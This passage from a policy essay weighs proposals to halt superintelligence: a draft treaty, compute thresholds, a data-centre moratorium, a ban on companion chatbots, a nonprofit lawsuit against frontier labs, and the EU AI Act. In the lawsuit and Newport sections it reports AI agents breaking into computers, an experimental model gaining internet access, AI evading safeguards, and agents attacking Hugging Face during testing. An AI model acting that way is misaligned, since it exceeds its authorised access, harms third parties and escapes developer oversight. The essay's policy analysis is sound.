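This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. METR's estimate from November 2026 implies that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially. The authors accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A treaty signed today would probably need such controls, but the draft leaves them largely to be worked out.

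The treaty's drafters admit that it has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. Scher points out that the market for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, was around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. In August 2025, Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion.

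The authors think even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs all this, and it is hard to disagree if the 10% is right. Ball's off-the-cuff estimate was 0.01%, or 800,000 expected deaths. If better AI would advance medicine even modestly over several decades, it could save more lives than that, and the treaty would do more harm than good.

### What the thresholds catch

A rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a language model:

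training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024, therefore needs

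6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is over six times the treaty's limit, but under the 10^25 threshold that triggers extra duties in the EU and would trigger the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Several US proposals, including SB 1047, have used 10^26. The table shows what each threshold would mean for a new training run of a given size.

| Training run | FLOP | Draft treaty | EU and Sanders–Casar (10^25) | SB 1047 (10^26) |
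|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Banned | Below | Below |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Banned | Above | Below |
| Largest runs of 2025 | Probably over 10^26 | Banned | Above | Above |

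The draft treaty has the lowest threshold and the most severe consequence. The paper proposing it counts 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep running those models but could not train replacements. The paper cites as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

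Other people who want to prevent superintelligence would set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the treaty proposals and find outright limits of 10^25 in one and 10^27 in two others, by Aguirre and by Miotti's group. A limit of 10^27 would probably have allowed every model that existed when it was proposed. But the largest training runs would reach it before long. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 months.

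Regulators also need to know how much computing power was actually used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing thresholds rely on developers' own reports. An outsider checking those reports with the rule of thumb could get a figure that is far too high. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the treaty authors' estimate. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25 and would wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold.

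### How a fixed limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will fit under a limit T after

t = log(C / T) / log(r) years.

The draft treaty uses a historical estimate of 3 for r, and newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, gives a central estimate of 6. A month after the treaty came out, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16 to 60 for recent models and forecast about 20 for the following year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed 10. The table applies these numbers to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today and the treaty's limit of 10^24.

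| Estimate | r | Years until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 3 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 20 | 1.5 |

None of these estimates is very good. Ho's 80% range runs from 2 to 50, which would mean anything from 14 months to over six years. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and they can train models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers rely on.

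There is also some evidence that a limit would last longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the best-known improvements help large models far more than small ones. Others had estimated that algorithms improved 22,000-fold over a decade, but at very small scales the gain might be only about 20-fold. If so, much of the measured progress depends on training ever larger models, which the treaty would forbid. However, the experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that drawing conclusions about real models from them requires extrapolating a very long way.

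Small models also improve by learning from the output of bigger ones, a technique called distillation. Ho thinks better data, including data made by other models, explains much of the recent progress. Under the treaty there would be no new, larger models to learn from, but the existing ones would still be available, so this source of progress would probably slow before it stopped.

Computing spent after the initial training weakens a threshold in another way. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model has to answer in one go. If the model can reason at length or try many times, 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit, might be enough without any improvement in training. The extra attempts are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

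OpenAI has already shown that a better model can need less computing power to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. The draft treaty counts post-training towards its limits, but not the computing used to run the finished model.

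### Banning research

A limit on computing alone would therefore work for a few years at best, and the authors want restrictions that work for decades. They could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would cover ordinary home computers, which they think governments should not monitor even if they could. So the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

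This goes much further than the bans on automated research in the US and UK bills, because it would apply to a professor with a whiteboard. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but that a ban on publishing them would, at a guess, deter 99.9% of people and nearly every corporation. That is believable for companies with shareholders and lawyers, but less so for a secret government laboratory, whose staff would be obeying orders.

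The draft treaty restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for superintelligence, which could miss progress made in small steps. Suppose five universities each publish a way of cleaning up training data that saves 20% of the computing. No single saving is dramatic, but together they cut the computing needed to about a third (0.8^5), which is a year of progress at the rate the treaty assumes.

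The draft would allow research on specific applications such as medicine, provided it doesn't advance AI's general abilities. The exception is humane, but researchers can't always predict whether their work will meet that condition. Google's researchers tested the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, mainly on translation. A regulator at the time might well have approved it as a better translation program.

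Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The treaty would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, checks on their workplaces, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could keep track of a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and AI agents that can do research add workers that payroll records don't show.

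Secrecy about dangerous science has precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing algorithms would affect many more people and would end up in court.

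### Finding hidden chips

A low limit is also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can spot most data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips, because these need large and distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

If the draft's assumptions about chip speed are right, the 100 chips in that container could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and a thousand could do it in 12 days. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, even 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to break the rule. MIRI's lower limit leaves a much larger margin of safety if everyone complies, but breaking it takes far fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Hiding a violation also gets easier each year, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster produce the same model.

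Inspectors would have other sources of information. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could track new ones from the start. Existing chips would be harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information connects 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think around a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

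### A halt to building data centres

Sanders proposed a cruder way to limit computing power six months before the bill to ban superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate as S. 4214 on 25 March, would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States and upgrades to existing ones. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a matching bill in the House.

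A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. An inspector can apply the second test without knowing what the computers are doing, but it would also cover a large liquid-cooled Bitcoin mine or a big supercomputer for forecasting the weather.

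Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly 20,000 H100s. The MIRI draft requires monitoring above 16 H100s, but it lets companies build as many data centres as they like, subject to inspection and possible limits on chip production. S. 4214 would stop companies from building new data centres but let them train anything they wanted at the sites they already have.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it:

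- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the industry's wealth.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- Local communities can reject a data centre, and the ones that go ahead create union jobs.

Despite its name, the data centre moratorium is a conditional ban, and some of its conditions are very demanding. For example, no law can guarantee that AI will never displace a worker. But Congress could end the halt whenever it liked, because one Congress cannot bind the next, so the conditions are more a statement of aims than a real constraint.

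Superintelligence is only one of those aims. The bill quotes the FLI Statement and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out, but most of its conditions concern money, work and the environment. The safety condition has the same gap as drug-style approval, because it applies only before release and does not cover internal use. Congress could meet every condition and end the halt without having any rule against building superintelligence.

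The bill's breadth wins it allies who don't care much about superintelligence. In November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. He wants it to last until Congress guarantees one item on Sanders's list, that data centres will not raise people's electricity rates (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*).

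A targeted rule could deal with electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a broad energy bill with a provision that data centres must pay for the power and grid improvements they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The vote was only procedural, but if a provision like this passed, Hawley might no longer have a reason to support a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who agrees that tech companies should bear these costs but calls a nationwide halt "blunt and economically costly". Hasan is right about electricity bills, because a rule about who pays solves the problem at much lower cost.

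### ControlAI's objections

One might expect ControlAI to welcome anything that slowed the AI companies down. But Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject an American ban on new data centres for the group. They have four main objections:

- Companies could build superintelligence in the data centres they already have.
- Companies would put the money they saved into better algorithms.
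- They could move development abroad.
- The United States would weaken itself while its rivals carried on.

**Existing sites.** The objection is correct but understates how fast the industry is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate holds steady, chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). If American companies' computing power had been growing at that rate, a one-year halt would leave them with about 40% of what they would otherwise have had, and a two-year halt with 16%.

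Limits on computing power matter to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep expanding an important kind of training, which teaches models to reason, at the same rate for only a year or two before running short of infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* took this as a sign that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow.

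The bill does not define "upgrading", and its effect on existing data centres depends heavily on that definition. AI chips typically last only a few years. If replacing worn-out chips counted as upgrading, existing sites would gradually lose capacity, but if it counted as maintenance, each new generation of chips would make the same buildings more powerful. Anyone who supports the bill because they worry about superintelligence should want Congress to define the term.

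Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs $73 now. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year over seven years, and part of it comes from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms. Ho's guess that better software multiplies progress by 10 each year supports their side more strongly. If that guess is right and more chips multiply progress by another 2.5, a halt to building data centres would cut the total from 25 to 10, a real reduction that would still leave progress very fast.

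The two factors are not fully independent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and some ideas only work in large models. So the halt would also slow software progress somewhat. Still, it could not stop progress towards superintelligence by itself, and MIRI concluded the same about limits on training. S. 4214 does not restrict research.

### Moving development abroad

The third objection, that companies can move abroad, applies to any national rule. If Congress banned new data centres, American companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates, and a ban on training or research would give them a similar reason to leave. Engineers can move even more easily than data centres. Leahy and Alfour mention Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose new company has a base in Israel, and researchers who have left American laboratories for Chinese ones.

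To keep companies from moving their data centres abroad, Section 4 of the Senate bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on Sanders's list. The ban would start at once, when probably no country, including the United States, would have such laws. An American company could not ship its Nvidia chips to Abu Dhabi, but it could still use existing data centres there or buy Chinese chips, which are improving. The bill also would not stop the company's engineers from emigrating.

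*Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, presents the export ban as a way to promote global coordination on AI safety. The idea is sound, since American technology is essential to most advanced AI chips and other governments want them. But the conditions for receiving the chips are too demanding. A country that banned superintelligence would still get none if it let data centres raise electricity bills or didn't require union jobs. China is very unlikely to give local communities a veto over construction in exchange for chips it is trying to make itself. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, whether a country can import the chips should depend only on its laws about superintelligence.

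The MIRI treaty deals with this more completely, because it would make every member responsible for what happens on its territory. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to run chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop any prohibited research. Only members could buy AI chips, which gives countries a good reason to join. Countries that refused and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, and then possibly action to disrupt their projects. Scher lists destroying infrastructure as one option. A treaty that might require an attack on another country's data centres carries a risk of war, which should be counted among its drawbacks.

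Leahy and Alfour also want an international agreement that takes effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country would have to stop first and hope the others followed. The bill's findings support this approach by quoting Hassabis's conditional offer and a similar one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Researchers at MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Pausing alone would therefore gain the United States little time and reduce its bargaining power.

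The best reply is that a conditional agreement restrains nobody until it takes effect, which may never happen. Meanwhile, companies build more data centres and chips spread to more places, making any later agreement harder to verify. A halt in the United States, which has the largest AI industry, would at least slow this down and give other governments some evidence that the country was serious. This is a decent argument for a short halt tied to negotiations and with a fixed end date, but S. 4214 has neither feature.

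ControlAI thinks any country should ban superintelligence even if others don't, but that countries should restrict precursors such as computing power together. Its British draft follows this for chips, only requiring records. But the draft's criminal offences also cover what ControlAI defines as precursors, and they would apply whatever other countries did. Britain has less of a lead to lose than the United States, but the Manchester security firm could still make the same complaint about unilateral disarmament that Leahy and Alfour make on behalf of America.

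## Bans on a business model, from companion chatbots to frontier AI

A ban on a business model would make superintelligence harder to profit from, whereas a limit on chips or research would make it harder to build. Some proposals would stop companies from selling one product, such as companion chatbots for children, and leave the rest of the industry alone. Others would stop companies from pursuing superintelligence as a business at all. So far a Senate committee has backed a ban on companion chatbots for children, while opponents of the superintelligence business have mostly gone to court.

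### Companion chatbots for minors

Companies market companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. On 28 October 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act to keep these products away from anyone under 18. Hawley later called for a moratorium on data centres. Parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves attended the bill's launch, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

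The bill defines an AI chatbot very broadly. The digital rights group EFF quotes the definition as covering services with "adaptive" or "context-responsive" output that the developer has not fully determined in advance. An AI companion is a chatbot that also gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies could not let minors use companions but could still offer them other chatbots. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *GUARD Act*, companies would have to require accounts and verify users' ages. They would also have to tell users of all ages that the chatbot is not human and has no professional credentials.

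The bill also creates crimes covering companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). As introduced, the bill set fines of up to $100,000 for each offence, and civil penalties of the same size for breaking the rules on companions, age checks and disclosure. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, a company that let 10,000 minors use a companion could owe $1 billion, which OpenAI could survive but most companion start-ups could not.

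The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. In late June it had nineteen cosponsors but had not yet received a vote in the full Senate, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

ITIF, a technology think tank, calls the bill a ban that would keep children off chatbots entirely, and says that many companions can help them as tutors, coaches or therapists. The first claim is overstated, since the bill lets minors use chatbots that are not companions. But it can be hard to tell which chatbots are companions. Replika clearly is one, because its maker advertises it that way. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but trained it to sound warm, and it will comfort a lonely teenager. A cautious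 lawyer might tell OpenAI to make ChatGPT much less warm for teenagers, or to bar them from using it.

EFF worries that the definitions could also cover search summaries and customer service bots. The original text exempts software that can discuss only a limited subject, which should exclude many of those bots. Search summaries are harder to exempt because people search for information on all kinds of subjects. For adults, the main burden of the bill would be having to prove their age before using such tools.

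### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's comparison of the case to earlier suits over music, films and video games, which courts had dismissed. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let most of the case go ahead.

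On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up a line of business that was still legal. The company was under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and the new bill, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed to the decision. It agreed to settle Garcia's case the following January.

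The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The loss of its young users does not clearly explain the bankruptcy, because its chief executive had said under-18s were less than a tenth of all users, and the company also had lawsuits to pay for and much larger competitors.

The bankruptcy did not take the product off the market either. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. According to Character.AI's announcement of the result, the service will keep running, but the buyer will not get the accounts and data of under-18s. So the restriction on minors may outlast the company that adopted it. Forty-two state attorneys general, according to a November report by TechSpot, objected to the company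 selling its users' chats, a problem that a ban on companions would not solve.

None of this affected the underlying models much. A companion is largely a general language model with instructions to stay in character, and the same model can write software or help with chemistry homework. Character.AI's founders had already returned to Google in 2024, where one of them, Noam Shazeer, became a technical lead on the Gemini models. After they left, Character.AI said it would rely more on models from other companies. If every companion app closed, the developers of those models would lose some customers but could keep training better models. The EU's bans on manipulative AI practices don't prevent that training either.

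Hawley and Blumenthal seem to accept this, because they put frontier risks in a separate bill. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to assess the risks of advanced AI. Hawley called it "pretty modest". The GUARD Act is a sensible way to deal with a harm that has identifiable victims and sellers, and the two senators do not present it as protection against superintelligence.

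### A lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) names three as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The fourth is the Alliance for Secure AI. Two months earlier, its head, Brendan Steinhauser, had wanted a "more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar bill.

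The order they want is hardly milder. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the lawsuit. It would also stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Although the plaintiffs rely on business law, the order would in effect be a class ban, because it covers the systems themselves, whether or not a company ever sells them.

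As a class ban, it would treat companies unevenly. Each company would have its own limit, so Meta could never catch up with Anthropic. Companies that the plaintiffs did not sue, including Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese laboratory, could overtake all five defendants. "More capable" is also a vague standard for an order that a judge would enforce with fines for contempt. If Google's next model were better at chemistry and slightly worse at translation, its lawyers could argue for months over whether it was more capable. The limit on autonomous research is clearer, and similar to the one in ControlAI's draft for Britain.

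California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, which the plaintiffs can then enforce through this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI repeatedly improve itself
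- trying to build general AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that might slip out of its developer's control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property across a community.

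**Who may sue?** Until 2004 anybody could bring a case under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Voters then limited private lawsuits to those who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association met this requirement and could sue the insurer Aetna, because it had spent staff time countering a policy that threatened its mission. The four nonprofits similarly say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This may well be enough to let them sue, though the companies will ask whether those resources went to the dangers of future models or to harms that existing chatbots already cause.

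State governments do not have this problem. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that these states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Both proposed restrictions are conditional, so they resemble Tegmark's licensing scheme more than the nonprofits' freeze.

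After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models. The lawsuit probably did little to cause the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October.

### The companies' own warnings

The plaintiffs get much of their evidence of danger from the people they are suing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Google DeepMind researchers wrote that general AI might arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity".

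These quotations make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They could also matter legally, because knowledge of a danger can help prove a nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous.

But the quotations vary in quality. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote one of the passages quoted in the complaint. Amodei's 25% is a personal guess, and he did not define the outcome as extinction. The strongest item is probably Anthropic's warning, in a filing for its sale of shares, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of such a filing, so lawyers tend to list everything they can think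 of. Even so, the warning is a formal statement by the company, and it supports the earlier argument that insurance cannot deal with the worst cases.

If frank estimates of the risk become evidence for shutting a company down, its executives have a reason to stop making them.

### Why the plaintiffs may lose

Judging by the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast", lawyers were sceptical of such cases before this one began. The biggest difficulty is that no existing law forbids building superintelligence. The claim about hacking is stronger, because breaking into computers is already illegal. The complaint describes AI agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database, trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. However, hacking laws usually require someone to act knowingly, and it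 is unclear whether a company does so when its agent breaks in against the company's wishes.

The plaintiffs can also argue that the companies' conduct is unfair even if it is lawful. California's appeals courts disagree about how to judge unfairness. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. A San Francisco judge using that test would face the same dispute Ball and Tegmark had over the probability of disaster, and would have no better way of settling it.

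A judge who accepted the evidence might still refuse to order a freeze. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI has evaded safeguards increasingly persuasive but the case for the freeze much harder to make. Hetzscholdt notes that we don't fully understand aircraft, medicines or financial markets either, yet we manage their risks. Courts generally try to order no more than is needed to correct the proven wrong. If that wrong is that agents broke into computers, a judge could require companies to test agents offline without restricting other AI research.

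The judge might also think that elected politicians should decide. California has passed SB 53, which puts safety duties on large frontier developers but allows them to keep developing. The companies will presumably argue that the legislature considered the risks and chose not to stop development. The plaintiffs can answer that regulating an activity does not mean approving every way of carrying it out.

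Free speech may be another obstacle. Character.AI's free-speech defence failed at an early stage of a case about one death, but an order that stopped five companies from publishing any better model would restrict far more speech in advance. American courts are very suspicious of advance restrictions on speech.

Delay also hurts the plaintiffs' case. No court had ruled by 13 November, and a case like this can take years. Without a temporary order, the companies would keep releasing better models. If the final ruling came in 2029, millions of people would have used these products for years, and a judge would be even more reluctant to order their withdrawal than to order a halt today.

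### Newport's case for stopping the chase

The plaintiffs expect superintelligence to be dangerous if companies succeed in building it. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the companies will fail but wants to intervene anyway. He thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

Newport's example is the attack on Hugging Face. Millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but Newport argues that OpenAI made this fairly ordinary technology dangerous because it wanted quick progress on a hacking test that it considered a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are.

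One reader replied that companies have to run such tests, because rivals and hostile states will use agents this way whatever OpenAI does. That is a good reason to test dangerous abilities, but not to test them where the agents can reach other people's computers.

Newport's argument is attractive because it does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. OpenAI's experiment was careless whether or not superintelligence is possible. That independence matters because Newport's own forecast looks doubtful. He calls self-improving AI a trope that Silicon Valley has repeated since the 1960s, whereas METR's November estimate implies that AI is already speeding up AI research.

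The argument does not lead very naturally to a ban on a business model, though. Newport blames the founders' beliefs more than commercial motives, although he allows that OpenAI may have wanted a good score before selling shares. He would like the companies to concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety procedures, which would make them more commercial. Rules on how laboratories contain dangerous experiments would address most of his complaint. He calls for intervention but does not say what the law should be.

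Other critics blame the profit motive. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as founded for the public good and now caught in an arms race for market share. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". If these critics are right, removing the profit should remove much of the danger, though it would remove less if Newport is right.

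### Three developers with different motives

A law against selling superintelligence would be easier to write than the kind of order the nonprofits want, but it would apply only if someone sold something. The table compares it with the law the nonprofits are using, for three kinds of developer.

| Developer | Law against selling superintelligence | California's Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
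| Company that uses its system only internally | Not caught | Probably caught |
| Government project | Not caught | Not caught |
| Nonprofit | Caught only if it charges | Possibly caught |

A ban on sales would not stop a company from building a superintelligence, keeping it in its own data centre and selling what it produces, such as drugs or software. The company could also use it to trade shares, which is plausible given that a Chinese hedge fund founded and paid for DeepSeek. Raw Story reports that Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too dangerous, and gave access only to a few cybersecurity companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test and had no customers, so a ban on sales would not have prevented the incident that worries people most. The Unfair Competition Law could cover internal use, because developing a system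 to make money is arguably a business practice even if nobody outside the company uses it.

Taking away the profit from superintelligence would do little to stop governments, because an army wants it for power. California's courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" that anyone can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and a state court would have great difficulty stopping a federal project under any law. A ban on private development might even help the government recruit, since thousands of engineers would be looking for work and the Pentagon already has contracts with AI companies. Anyone who shares Ball's fear of tyranny should find the failure to cover governments the most worrying gap.

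**Nonprofits.** A ban on sales would not cover a charity that gave a superintelligence away, although free copies would be harder to control than a paid service. The Unfair Competition Law can apply to nonprofits that behave like businesses, and the lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. A university laboratory with no customers would have a better argument that the law does not apply to it.

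OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In an earlier letter, Public Citizen praised the idea behind OpenAI's founding, that society cannot simply rely on profit-seeking companies to develop AI responsibly. Public Citizen argued that if OpenAI had abandoned its public purpose, California law required it to dissolve and transfer its assets to another charity. Dissolution would punish OpenAI for abandoning that purpose, but it would not make the models safer. Elon Musk also sued OpenAI over its change of direction, and Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that a court threw out the claims.

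### What changing the incentives can do

OpenAI's history also shows why a ban on profit could have a large effect. As a nonprofit it raised only about $130 million in donations, and it created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to raise about $64 billion by selling shares to the public, and a charity trying to build superintelligence would struggle to raise a hundredth of that.

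Suppose a company can develop its next model for $50 billion. It expects to earn $40 billion from ordinary products and sees a 5% chance that the model leads to a superintelligence worth $1 trillion. The expected return is

$40 billion + 0.05 × $1 trillion = $90 billion,

so investors pay for it. If the law forbids anyone to profit from superintelligence, the expected return falls to $40 billion and the project stops. Nobody has to inspect the company or decide how intelligent its model is.

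But if the ordinary products would earn $60 billion, the company goes ahead anyway. The leading developers are roughly in this position. Their customers pay for each improvement in coding or office work, and the same improvements bring superintelligence closer. To deter these developers, a ban would have to cover the ordinary products too, which would make it nearly as broad as the nonprofits' freeze. Duties triggered by a developer's size avoid this problem because they apply regardless of which product makes the money.

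A binding rule would also help companies that want to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow their development together, which the users call an illegal restraint on competition. The nonprofits are suing the same four companies because they will not stop. If a court or statute requires a company to slow down, the company has not made an agreement with its rivals, and it need not fear losing customers to them while it waits.

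## The EU AI Act's banned practices and its duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It bans ten practices and separately puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, but it does not ban superintelligence.

The bans apply to AI systems, meaning products such as ChatGPT, while the safety duties apply to the models inside them, such as GPT-5. This distinction matters a lot when a company does not release a model.

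### The ten banned practices

Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems for:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
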